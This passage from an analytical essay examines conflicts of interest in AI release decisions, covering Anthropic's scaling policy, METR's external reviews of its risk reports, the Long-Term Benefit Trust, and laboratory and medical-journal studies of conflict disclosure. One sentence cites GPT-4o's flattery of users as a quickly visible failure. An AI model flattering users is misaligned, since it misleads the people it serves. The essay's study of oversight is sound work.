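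The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The two signers can therefore propose redefining the threshold at which they become subject to compulsory review. Anthropic has reasonable grounds for its revisions, since the threshold has proved hard to define, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision clarifies the threshold or is merely convenient.

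### METR's review of the February report

In March 2026, METR began reviewing the section of Anthropic's first Risk Report on the possibility that AI might automate research so fully that progress became dangerously fast. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of this kind of catastrophe.

METR saw the report, an internal review, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster research, and the questions in a staff survey. It could also draw on material from its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), including answers to more than two dozen questions. The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication, but did neither. The review discloses all of this but includes no statement about financial or personal ties between the two organisations.

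METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the section's conclusion right but the evidence for it inadequate. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

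Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them. It also criticised the survey's wording, which included a statement to staff that the results would help to rule out a higher danger level and a reference to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

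This looks much like the wishful reading of evidence that Moore and Loewenstein describe. Anthropic questioned only the answers that pointed to danger, which could happen without anyone being dishonest. The respondents were also employees, most of whom presumably owned shares, although METR's criticisms were about the survey's design.

METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate research, but METR said AI could speed up progress enormously even if humans still chose the direction.

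METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The signers could not have had the evidence from public use when they decided to release the model.

The review led to only small visible changes. METR dropped two criticisms from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey and add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. METR had also recommended tracking earlier signs of faster progress, and Anthropic's next report discussed such indicators, though the company may have planned that anyway. METR sent Anthropic its final drafts after seven weeks and published them in May, long after the model's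 release, so the review could improve later reports but not the decision to release the model.

### The August report and a disputed threshold

METR had much better access when it reviewed the same subject in Anthropic's August report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

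The issue was whether AI had helped to double the pace at which Anthropic's models were improving, which is one of two ways to cross the automated-research threshold. Anthropic said publicly that research had become faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

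METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

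Figures of 1.97 and 2 indicate almost the same level of danger, but crossing the threshold can make external review compulsory, which gives the company a reason to treat a borderline figure as falling short. Anthropic accepted a review anyway, and without it the public would not have known that the private report expressed less confidence.

Then, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the amendment, it had written in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

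Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the policy requires external review when a report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold as a company but none of its current models has, Anthropic could argue that external review remains optional. The Trust could settle the matter by requesting a review.

Better access also came with heavier redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside its review, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That is a serious safety reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

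### How independent METR is

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's policy bars relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends or people who share an office building. METR could therefore comply with the policy even if its staff found it awkward to accuse friends or people who work in the same building.

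METR has publicly criticised Anthropic for miscounting a survey answer and playing down the acceleration, which is some evidence of candour. But when it reviewed the sabotage report, the February section and the August research section, METR agreed each time with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. Anthropic may have been right each time, but these reviews never tested whether METR would publish a finding that a model was too dangerous, or whether Anthropic would let it.

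The terms of independent review have at least improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of another part of the August report, was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could still veto its publication. In October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a report for a Japanese news site.

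*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this access as a voluntary, unilateral commitment by Anthropic and proposes that legislation include embedded evaluators. Until it does, Gyges is right that the company could end the arrangement. The embarrassment of ending it offers some protection, but a company that expected a damning review might prefer that embarrassment to the review.

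### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust comes closer to structural separation than anything else at Anthropic. Anthropic announced it in September 2023 with five trustees, none of whom had a financial interest in the company. They came mostly from charities and research organisations. One was Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Under the original design, trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors, and elect a share of Anthropic's directors that grows to a majority.

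This gives people without shares a strong but indirect power. If trustees thought the executives were approving unsafe models, they could choose directors willing to replace the chief executive, but that would be a slow and drastic way to stop one release. OpenAI's committee can halt a model directly, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Trust a veto only over reports that rely heavily on marginal risk.

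The Trust's powers may not be secure. The 2023 design allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe for an untested arrangement, and it would be useful if trustees behaved badly. But if the provision survived the stock market listing, shareholders could have both a motive and the power to weaken trustees who blocked a very profitable model.

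The trustees also depend on the company for much of what they know. The policy guarantees them regular briefings and the internal criticism of each report, but Anthropic's staff prepare both. The trustees' power to order an external review is valuable partly because it gives them another source of information.

### Complaints from employees

Employees may notice a problem that no reviewer would find. They can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the Officer. If the complaint is about the Officer, one of the recipients must be a director. The policy has no similar requirement for complaints about the chief executive, even though an executive who receives one might well report to the chief executive.

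Anthropic must investigate complaints, protect complainants from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, which rules out the kind of exit agreement that Saunders criticised at OpenAI. An employee with $44 million in stock may still hesitate to say something that could lower its price.

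About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not cover the substance of decisions, so it could reveal, for example, that the company failed to send a report to the Trust, but not that the executives approved a bad one.

### The case for leaving the decision with executives

There are good reasons for executives to make the final decision. They know the most about the models and can act on what they learn by delaying a launch or moving engineers onto a safeguard. If an outside reviewer had to approve each release, executives could blame the reviewer when something went wrong. And a reviewer who would be blamed for an accident but gain nothing from a useful product might reject too many safe models.

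There are also too few people who could take over the decision. Anthropic calls external review an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. METR's small team could hardly take responsibility for every release at a company with more than 5,000 employees.

These arguments support giving executives responsibility, but not exempting them from checks or conflict rules. OpenAI's executives also make their company's decision, but a committee can stop them. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for the industry if third parties determined whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

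Executives with large stakes do sometimes restrict releases. On 30 November 2026, the month Anthropic went public, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause could cost shareholders a great deal, and Amodei is one of the largest. But it may also help the company by preventing an accident or encouraging regulation that would slow its rivals, so we can't infer from it how he weighs safety against profit. The pause also doesn't necessarily stop Anthropic from using new models for its own research, where the danger of runaway progress would arise. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would judge when it was safe to resume.

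## Experiments on advisers who disclose a conflict

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists its signers' shareholdings beside its safety approvals, so we can't tell from their records what effect such disclosure would have. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which one person advises another, earns more if the advice is wrong, and in some versions must disclose this. Disclosure made the advice worse in several of these experiments and better in others. The result seems to depend mainly on whether the adviser can avoid the conflict and what the listener can do after learning of it.

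### Coin jars and house prices

In the best-known of these experiments, students guessed the value of jars of coins (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*). Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the procedure and results in full.

The experimenters assigned 147 students to be either advisers or listeners. Listeners saw a jar of money for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined it up close, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a listener to read. Listeners earned up to $5 for an accurate guess of its value.

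One group of advisers, like the listener, earned more when the listener guessed accurately. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more, up to $5.50, the further the listener's guess rose above the true value. For about half of these conflicted advisers, the listener saw a note in bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. For the rest, the listener was not told about the conflict. All advisers then gave the experimenters a private estimate and could earn up to $2 more if it was accurate.

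The six jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives averages for each group.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

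Listeners who knew about the conflict departed further from the advice, by $7.64 on average instead of $5.17, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). But the suggestions had risen by $4, so the larger adjustment didn't offset the increase. The listeners' average guess was almost exactly right, but only because people tended to underestimate the jars' value and the inflated advice happened to cancel this out. Individual guesses were further off, and listeners earned about a fifth less than when the conflict was hidden, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

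A later study used the sale prices of local houses, which people are better at judging. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) includes research on this game along with three other studies. Cain's dissertation describes a version with 261 participants. Each adviser saw recent sale prices and tax valuations that the listener did not, advised the same listener for four rounds, and copied out the disclosure by hand.

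Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates, compared with about $52,000 for advisers who disclosed the conflict. Listeners who were told of the conflict discounted the advice by roughly $14,000 more, but the suggestions had risen by about $19,000. Listeners earned $0.87 per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it, and this time the difference was statistically significant.

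People find it hard to ignore a number they have heard, even when they know it is wrong. Cain and Moore gave 112 students quiz questions with suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. For the population of the United States, which was 281 million, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that it was random. None of the warnings made a significant difference, and the students' answers were still biased towards the suggestions.

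This suggests that clearer wording is unlikely to fix disclosure. Cain and colleagues had more success in the 2011 paper when they showed listeners biased and unbiased advice side by side. For an AI model, that would mean publishing an independent opinion next to the company's own risk assessment, which requires more than a disclosure form.

### Why the advice got worse

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel less responsible for the listener after giving a warning (moral licensing), or they may raise the figure to offset the discount they expect the listener to apply (strategic exaggeration).

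Moral licensing can affect only advisers who care about the listener, since the others have no restraint to lose. Cain concludes that disclosure may do the most harm where ethical norms were keeping bias in check. This is a concern for AI companies, where many of the people who write risk assessments chose the job because they worry about the risks. Strategic exaggeration doesn't require a conscience, but advisers have to believe that listeners will discount their advice because of the disclosure. It can be well meant, if an adviser expects too large a discount and inflates the figure so that the listener ends up near the truth.

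The higher suggestions in the coin and house games fit both explanations, but the advisers' private estimates help distinguish them. Disclosure raised those estimates by 16 cents per jar and about $700 per house, and neither change was statistically significant. Disclosure affected advisers' suggestions far more than their beliefs. By contrast, the negotiating agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment seemed to believe their own biased valuations.

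The games are therefore evidence that a signer with private doubts about a model might express fewer of them after disclosing a stake. They provide little evidence that disclosure would make a sincere signer's judgment worse or better.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

In the coin and house games, advisers could not choose how the experimenters paid them. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether disclosure works better when advisers have that choice.

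Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew exactly how many were filled in. The listener saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the total to within ten. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser had a conflict, earning $5 if the listener guessed too high and $10 if the guess was too high by 100 or more. In the second, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose between earning $5 if the listener was accurate and earning $10 if the listener guessed at least 100 dots too high.

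| | Unavoidable conflict, hidden | Unavoidable conflict, disclosed | Avoidable conflict, no disclosure | Avoidable conflict, disclosure required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers with a conflict | 100% | 100% | 63% | 33% |
| Adviser's average overstatement (dots) | 29 | 92 | 62 | 8 |
| Listener's average overestimate (dots) | 14 | 100 | 28 | 19 |
| Listeners within ten dots | 28% | 13% | 14% | 35% |
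| Listener's average earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 | $0.71 | $1.73 |

When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure more than tripled their average overstatement. Listeners trusted advice less when the conflict was disclosed, rating it 2.98 out of 5 rather than 3.48, but on average they still guessed even higher than the advisers suggested.

When advisers could refuse a conflict of interest, disclosure roughly halved the share who accepted it. Advisers who refused earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted. Of those who refused, 74% gave an ethical reason. Listeners guessed accurately more often and earned more than twice as much.

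Under required disclosure, advisers overstated the number of dots by eight on average, which makes the advice look slightly better than it was. Advisers who refused the conflict understated the number by 14 on average, while those who accepted it overstated it by 52, so the errors partly cancelled. A listener whose adviser had accepted the conflict still got poor advice.

Disclosure did not make advisers who chose the conflict exaggerate more. They exaggerated less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it easier to excuse bias in a situation they couldn't avoid than in one they chose. The result points to moral licensing rather than strategic exaggeration, because an adviser who chose the conflict has just as much reason to expect people to discount the advice as one who had no choice. But only 17 advisers accepted the conflict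 knowing that they would have to disclose it, and they may have been unusual.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers and students as listeners, added voluntary disclosure. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when they had to disclose it and 24% when disclosure was voluntary. About half of the listeners guessed accurately under either form of disclosure, compared with 30% without disclosure. In the voluntary group, all 65 advisers who turned down the conflict told their listener they had done so, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed it.

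Voluntary disclosure probably worked because the experimenters told listeners when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and advisers knew in advance that this would happen. Outside the laboratory, people often don't notice when information is withheld. Sah and Loewenstein cite evidence that films withheld from critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some viewers don't take the missing reviews as a bad sign. To get the same effect as the experiments, an AI company that made disclosure voluntary would have to show beside each signer's name whether they had declined to disclose.

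*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) cites research on American states that required public disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Disclosure there seems to have reduced small conflicts but not large ones, and large ones are the concern when executives hold billions in stock.

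### Pressure on the listener

A disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. Half of them advised the other half on which of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A had better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test preferred it. Advisers with a conflict of interest got a roll of their own only if the person they advised chose die B.

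Listeners could see both lists of prizes, so they didn't need the advice. Yet among those with a conflicted adviser, 42% chose the worse die when they didn't know about the conflict, and 76% did when the adviser disclosed it. With disclosure, listeners trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure comes across as a request for a favour. The wording may have contributed, since advisers had to write that it was in their interest for the listener to choose die B.

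Listeners may also worry that turning down advice after a disclosure will cause offence by implying that the adviser is dishonest. Reluctance to imply this is called insinuation anxiety. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) tested it on 253 ferry passengers who had filled in a short survey. A man working for the experimenters offered each passenger either $5 in cash or a lottery ticket worth $4.72 on average.

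| What the man told the passenger | Share who chose the lottery |
|---|---|
| No advice | 8% |
| Recommended the lottery | 20% |
| Recommended it and mentioned that it carried some risk | 17% |
| Recommended it and disclosed that he would get a small bonus | 42% |

Disclosure raised the share of women who took the lottery from 15% to 47% but barely changed the share of men who did. The same middle-aged man advised all the passengers, so the result may have more to do with status or authority than with gender. Results from a single adviser are weak evidence for either explanation.

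In three further experiments, people imagined being patients whose doctor had disclosed a conflict. They reported more insinuation anxiety in all three, but said they would be less likely to follow the advice in two and about equally likely in the third. The social pressure may be weaker when people only imagine the conversation. The net effect of disclosure probably depends on whether distrust or embarrassment is stronger in a given setting.

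Directors of an AI company could feel strong embarrassment about rejecting a conflicted colleague's advice. Suppose the chief executive tells the board, "I own a great deal of stock, and I think this model is safe to release." A director who votes against the release may seem to be calling the chief executive corrupt. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, listeners felt less pressure if someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, if they could decide in private, or if they could change their minds later. A board could easily adopt all three measures. The company secretary could circulate the signers' holdings before the meeting, and directors could vote by secret ballot and confirm the vote a day later.

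Members of the public who read a risk report at home face no such pressure, but they may still misread the disclosure. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a blogger's disclosure could increase readers' trust in the blogger's expertise unless the readers stopped to think about the disclosure. Expert readers may not react. Maderer (2019) describes a trial in which disclosures made no difference to peer reviewers' ratings of papers. Readers who do react may reject advice that was right, a problem that Sah and Feiler (2020) examine in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*. An AI company would face this problem if customers avoided a safe model because the person who honestly signed off on it owned shares in the company.

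### Experiments in which disclosure helped

Disclosure has also improved advice from people who could not refuse the conflict. The clearest case is an experiment in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009). Unlike in the coin game, listeners could walk away, and in some versions they could also punish the adviser.

Church and Kuang paired 202 students as investors and advisers. Each investor had $10 and could put some of it into a risky asset. The asset doubled the money if the investor guessed a hidden number to within ten, and halved it otherwise. The adviser knew that the number lay between 26 and 50, so an honest estimate was 38. Advisers earned more the higher the investor guessed, but only if the investor put some money in. Where sanctions were available, an investor who lost money could pay $1 to have the adviser fined $2.50 for advice more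 than ten away from the hidden number.

Without disclosure, the advice was 20 points away from the honest estimate on average, whether or not investors could impose a fine. With disclosure alone it was 15 points away, and with disclosure and fines together it was 10. Only the 10-point gap was significantly smaller than the others. In that group, 15% of investors chose to use the fine, so most of its effect seems to have come from the threat.

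Cain and Banker discuss two other sets of encouraging results in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Sah argued in a 2019 paper that disclosure reduces bias among doctors by reminding them of medicine's strong norm of putting patients first. But in *The Professionalism Paradox* (2022), Sah argued that a sense of professionalism makes people more vulnerable to conflicts of interest.

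Cain and Banker think all three results depend on lies being unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt told advisers almost exactly the true value, and the feedback often exposed advice that fell outside that narrow range. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the fine applied automatically to a bad adviser once the investor had asked for it. Some of Sah's medical advisers recommended an option they knew was clearly worse for the patient, while the financial advisers in the same research could plausibly believe their advice. Cain and Banker argue that when Sah removed that difference, the results showed only that disclosure discourages deliberate lying. A real doctor with a conflict of interest usually faces an uncertain case and believes that the profitable treatment is also the right one.

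This is a strong objection to relying on reputation and fines. Church and Kuang concede part of it, noting that it can be hard in practice to tell whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck. But the objection does not explain all the favourable evidence.

In Church and Kuang's experiment, disclosure did not make the advice worse even when investors could not punish advisers. Each adviser and investor met only once, so advisers had no reputation to protect. Church and Kuang think advisers held back from giving worse advice because a suspicious investor could keep the money. When the conflict was disclosed, 22% of investors kept it, and none did when it was not disclosed. The comparison included only 54 pairs, too few to rule out a small harmful effect.

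The dot experiments are another difficulty for Cain and Banker's argument. The advisers knew the exact answer, so any large overstatement was a deliberate lie, but the listeners had no way to detect it. Disclosure still improved the advice when advisers could refuse the conflict, because it left fewer of them with a reason to lie.

Cain and Banker argue that experiments on deliberate exaggeration are weak evidence about unintended bias. That criticism also applies to some of the evidence on their own side. The dot advisers whose advice got worse after disclosure were lying too. The coin and house advisers could plausibly have believed their suggestions, as Cain and Banker point out, but their private estimates show that on average they didn't. The best evidence on unintended bias may be the private estimates, which disclosure hardly changed.

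### How well the results have held up

In 2019, Sah published a replication of the house-price study from Cain and colleagues' 2011 paper. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, but Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure led listeners to guess higher, discount the advice more or become less accurate. The harm to listeners is therefore less certain than the effect on advisers.

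Sah has written several papers with Cain and Loewenstein, so the replication was not fully independent. Deck and Tracy ran a more independent test, a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to think about their reputations. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and they suggest that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is some evidence that reputation does not reliably make disclosure work.

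Researchers have studied moral licensing much more widely, usually by testing whether people behave worse after doing something good. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares the idea to a "moral balance sheet", on which good deeds build up credit. Blanken (2015) combined 91 studies, with 7,397 participants in total, and estimated a modest effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that the true effect is smaller.

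A more recent meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), found that the effect is larger when other people are watching. If that applies to disclosure, a signer who declares a stake in front of colleagues may feel freer to act on it than one who fills in a private form. The comparison is loose, though, because most of these studies are about credit for a good deed, whereas a conflicted adviser may just feel that the listener can now look after themselves.

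### From paid games to AI sign-off

An AI executive's shares look more like the conflict that advisers could not avoid. Advisers in the dot experiment gave up about $1.50 by refusing the conflict, but the average Anthropic employee would have to give up tens of millions of dollars. A founder can't decline shares received years ago or sell them all at once. If the same executives will sign with or without disclosure, the discouraging results found when the conflict was unavoidable are more relevant.

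Disclosure could have more effect on people who haven't yet joined the company. If every approval had to list its signers' holdings, a new director or safety reviewer would have a reason to ask for a salary without stock. But the company would have to offer such a salary, and many candidates would turn it down.

Reputation and fines work only if somebody eventually learns whether the signer was right. Some failures show up quickly, as GPT-4o's flattery did. But a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe would almost certainly cause none, and the executive who approved it would look as good as one who had approved a safe model. Signers also have few chances to get feedback. They judge only a few major models a year, whereas the house-price advisers made four judgments in one session.

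Another difference is that a signer decides as well as advises. The coin-jar adviser had to persuade someone else and could always name a higher figure. An executive with the final say doesn't have to persuade anyone inside the company, and a "yes" can't be exaggerated. Strategic exaggeration is therefore more likely in the documents around the decision. Staff writing a risk assessment might call a risk "very low" instead of "low" if they expected the board or a regulator to discount work by shareholders.

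Moral licensing could affect the sign-off decision. An executive might feel that customers who know about the stake and still use the model have accepted the risk. This is a poor excuse when the danger is a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because most of the potential victims never chose to rely on the company's judgment. In the experiments, the person who received the warning was also the one who could lose money, so none of them tested whether an adviser feels the same licence when the losses fall on strangers.

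Finally, most of the advisers in these experiments worked alone, whereas AI companies use committees. Cain reviews research suggesting that groups tend to be more selfish than individuals, and that self-interested arguments often spread once someone has voiced them. A committee member could easily argue that the group had followed the rules by disclosing the conflict.

Voting can magnify a shared bias even if nobody influences anyone else. In the coin game, roughly 70% of advisers who disclosed a conflict exaggerated more than the average adviser with a hidden one. Disclosure doesn't explain the whole 70%, since many advisers with a hidden conflict also exaggerated more than their group's average. If each member of a five-person committee had a 70% chance of favouring an exaggerated claim and decided independently, a majority would favour it 84% of the time. If each member's chance were 30%,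 a majority would favour it only 16% of the time. So a committee helps if most of its members would resist the bias by themselves, and makes things worse if they wouldn't.

A committee may miss a colleague's bias even when it examines what that colleague disclosed. Bruton and Sacco found that people who reviewed other researchers' financial disclosures tended to be swayed by their own interests or their institution's. Five shareholders reviewing a sixth shareholder's stake may well decide it is no concern. Cain acknowledges that a determined minority can sometimes change a group's mind, but members who object on ethical grounds may also leave, and the group then loses the people most likely to resist.

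## Medical journals: disclosure to reviewers and readers

For decades, medical journals have required authors to disclose conflicts of interest, so researchers have been able to study disclosure among people doing their real jobs. The parallel with AI is fairly close. A drug company often pays for the trial of its own product, and its employees may help design the trial, analyse the data and write the paper, much as an AI developer's staff test its models and write the risk report.

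### What authors declare and who checks it

Most leading journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* requires authors to declare anything that might bias their work or seem to. On the standard form, they list grants, consulting fees, patents, shares and similar ties from the previous 36 months. They must also state in the published article who paid for the work, what part the sponsor played in the design, analysis and writing, and whether they had access to the data.

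The rules are stricter for the people who judge a paper. Reviewers and editors who make final decisions should step aside if they might be biased. An executive who approves an AI model is in a similar position to such an editor, so by the journals' standard, one who owns shares in the company would have to hand over the decision as well as disclose the shares.

Practice is looser than the rules. *Payments by Drug and Medical Device Manufacturers to US Peer Reviewers* studied 1,962 American doctors who reviewed for four major journals and found that 59% had taken industry money between 2020 and 2022. Most of the money was research funding paid through institutions, and it may not have come from companies with a stake in the papers the doctors reviewed. In *Conflict of interest in the peer review process*, a survey of published reviews, 28% to 30% of reviewers' reports had no conflict statement,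 and none of the 31 named editors had one.

Authors fill in the form themselves. The ICMJE treats a deliberate omission as misconduct, but it does not tell journals in its disclosure rules to check the form against other records. In the United States, outsiders can check it against Open Payments, a public database in which drug and device makers must report their payments to doctors.

These checks find many undisclosed payments. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* found that, of 116 authors with relevant conflicts, 77% disclosed everything, 10% disclosed some payments and 13% disclosed none. A 2026 review, *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, cites ten studies of people who write treatment guidelines, 32% of whom had undisclosed payments. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES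 annual meeting presentations* found that 12% of authors at two annual meetings of an American surgical society had significant undisclosed payments. Most authors had no significant payments to declare, but half of the 165 who did had declared nothing.

Some of these authors probably forgot a payment or thought it irrelevant. Researchers found the omissions only because the companies had reported the same payments separately. No comparable database covers the shareholdings of the staff who write AI risk assessments.

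Some journals refuse certain articles from authors with conflicts of interest. In 2014 the BMJ announced a ban on editorials and clinical education articles by authors with financial ties to relevant companies. Readers can examine a trial report's methods and numbers, but an editorial rests mostly on its author's judgment. An AI risk assessment resembles both because it contains test results and a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

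Bans can leave a journal short of authors. The New England Journal of Medicine adopted a similar rule in 1990 but narrowed it to significant financial interests in 2002, because its editors had struggled to find enough experts with no financial ties. AI companies would face the same shortage if they looked for signers who understood frontier models and had no stake in any developer.

### A trial with real peer reviewers

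Journals usually show authors' disclosures to editors and readers, but not always to the peer reviewers who recommend whether to publish. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) tested whether showing reviewers the disclosures would make a difference in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*. They worked with the Annals of Emergency Medicine, one of more than 5,400 journals that use the ICMJE disclosure form.

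Between 2014 and 2018, software assigned the reviewers of each paper alternately to two groups. One group received an email with the authors' exact disclosures, or a note that the authors had declared no conflicts. The other received only the paper. Neither group knew the authors' names. The main analysis compared the scores, from 1 to 5, that the two groups gave the same 888 papers.

| Papers | Average score with disclosure | Average score without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
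|---|---|---|---|
| All 888 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| 319 with a declared conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| 115 with commercial funding | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

The journal's editors had said that a difference of about 0.4 points would change their decision on a paper. The trial was large enough to rule out a drop of that size, even for the papers with commercial funding. Scores for methods, objectivity and other qualities barely changed either.

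In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who responded remembered the email, so the reviewers had not just missed it. They also said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. Yet when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, their answers were almost identical to their real scores.

One explanation is that the declared conflicts looked minor. The form covers government and university grants as well as company money, and reviewers tended to disagree that the declared conflicts were significant. Another is that nobody had told the reviewers what to do about a conflict. A reviewer who learns that a company paid the author could recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or ask for a second opinion, and journals have no agreed guidance on which to choose.

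The trial covered a single journal and did not measure editors' decisions or analyse the text of the reviews. It also provides little evidence about how disclosure affects authors, because every author had to fill in the form whether or not the reviewers saw it. If the form made authors more careful, it did so in both groups.

### Doctors who discounted sound trials

Kesselheim and colleagues found a much stronger reaction in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented trials of three made-up drugs. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read three summaries, which varied in the trial's rigor and in whether the funder was listed as a large drug company, listed as the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or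 not mentioned.

The doctors could tell strong methods from weak ones, but they rated company-funded trials lower at every level of rigour. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company's trial as after an NIH trial, according to American Medical News (2012). This worried the researchers, who thought doctors should judge a trial mainly by its methods. Patients lose out when their doctors dismiss a company's large, careful trial of a good drug.

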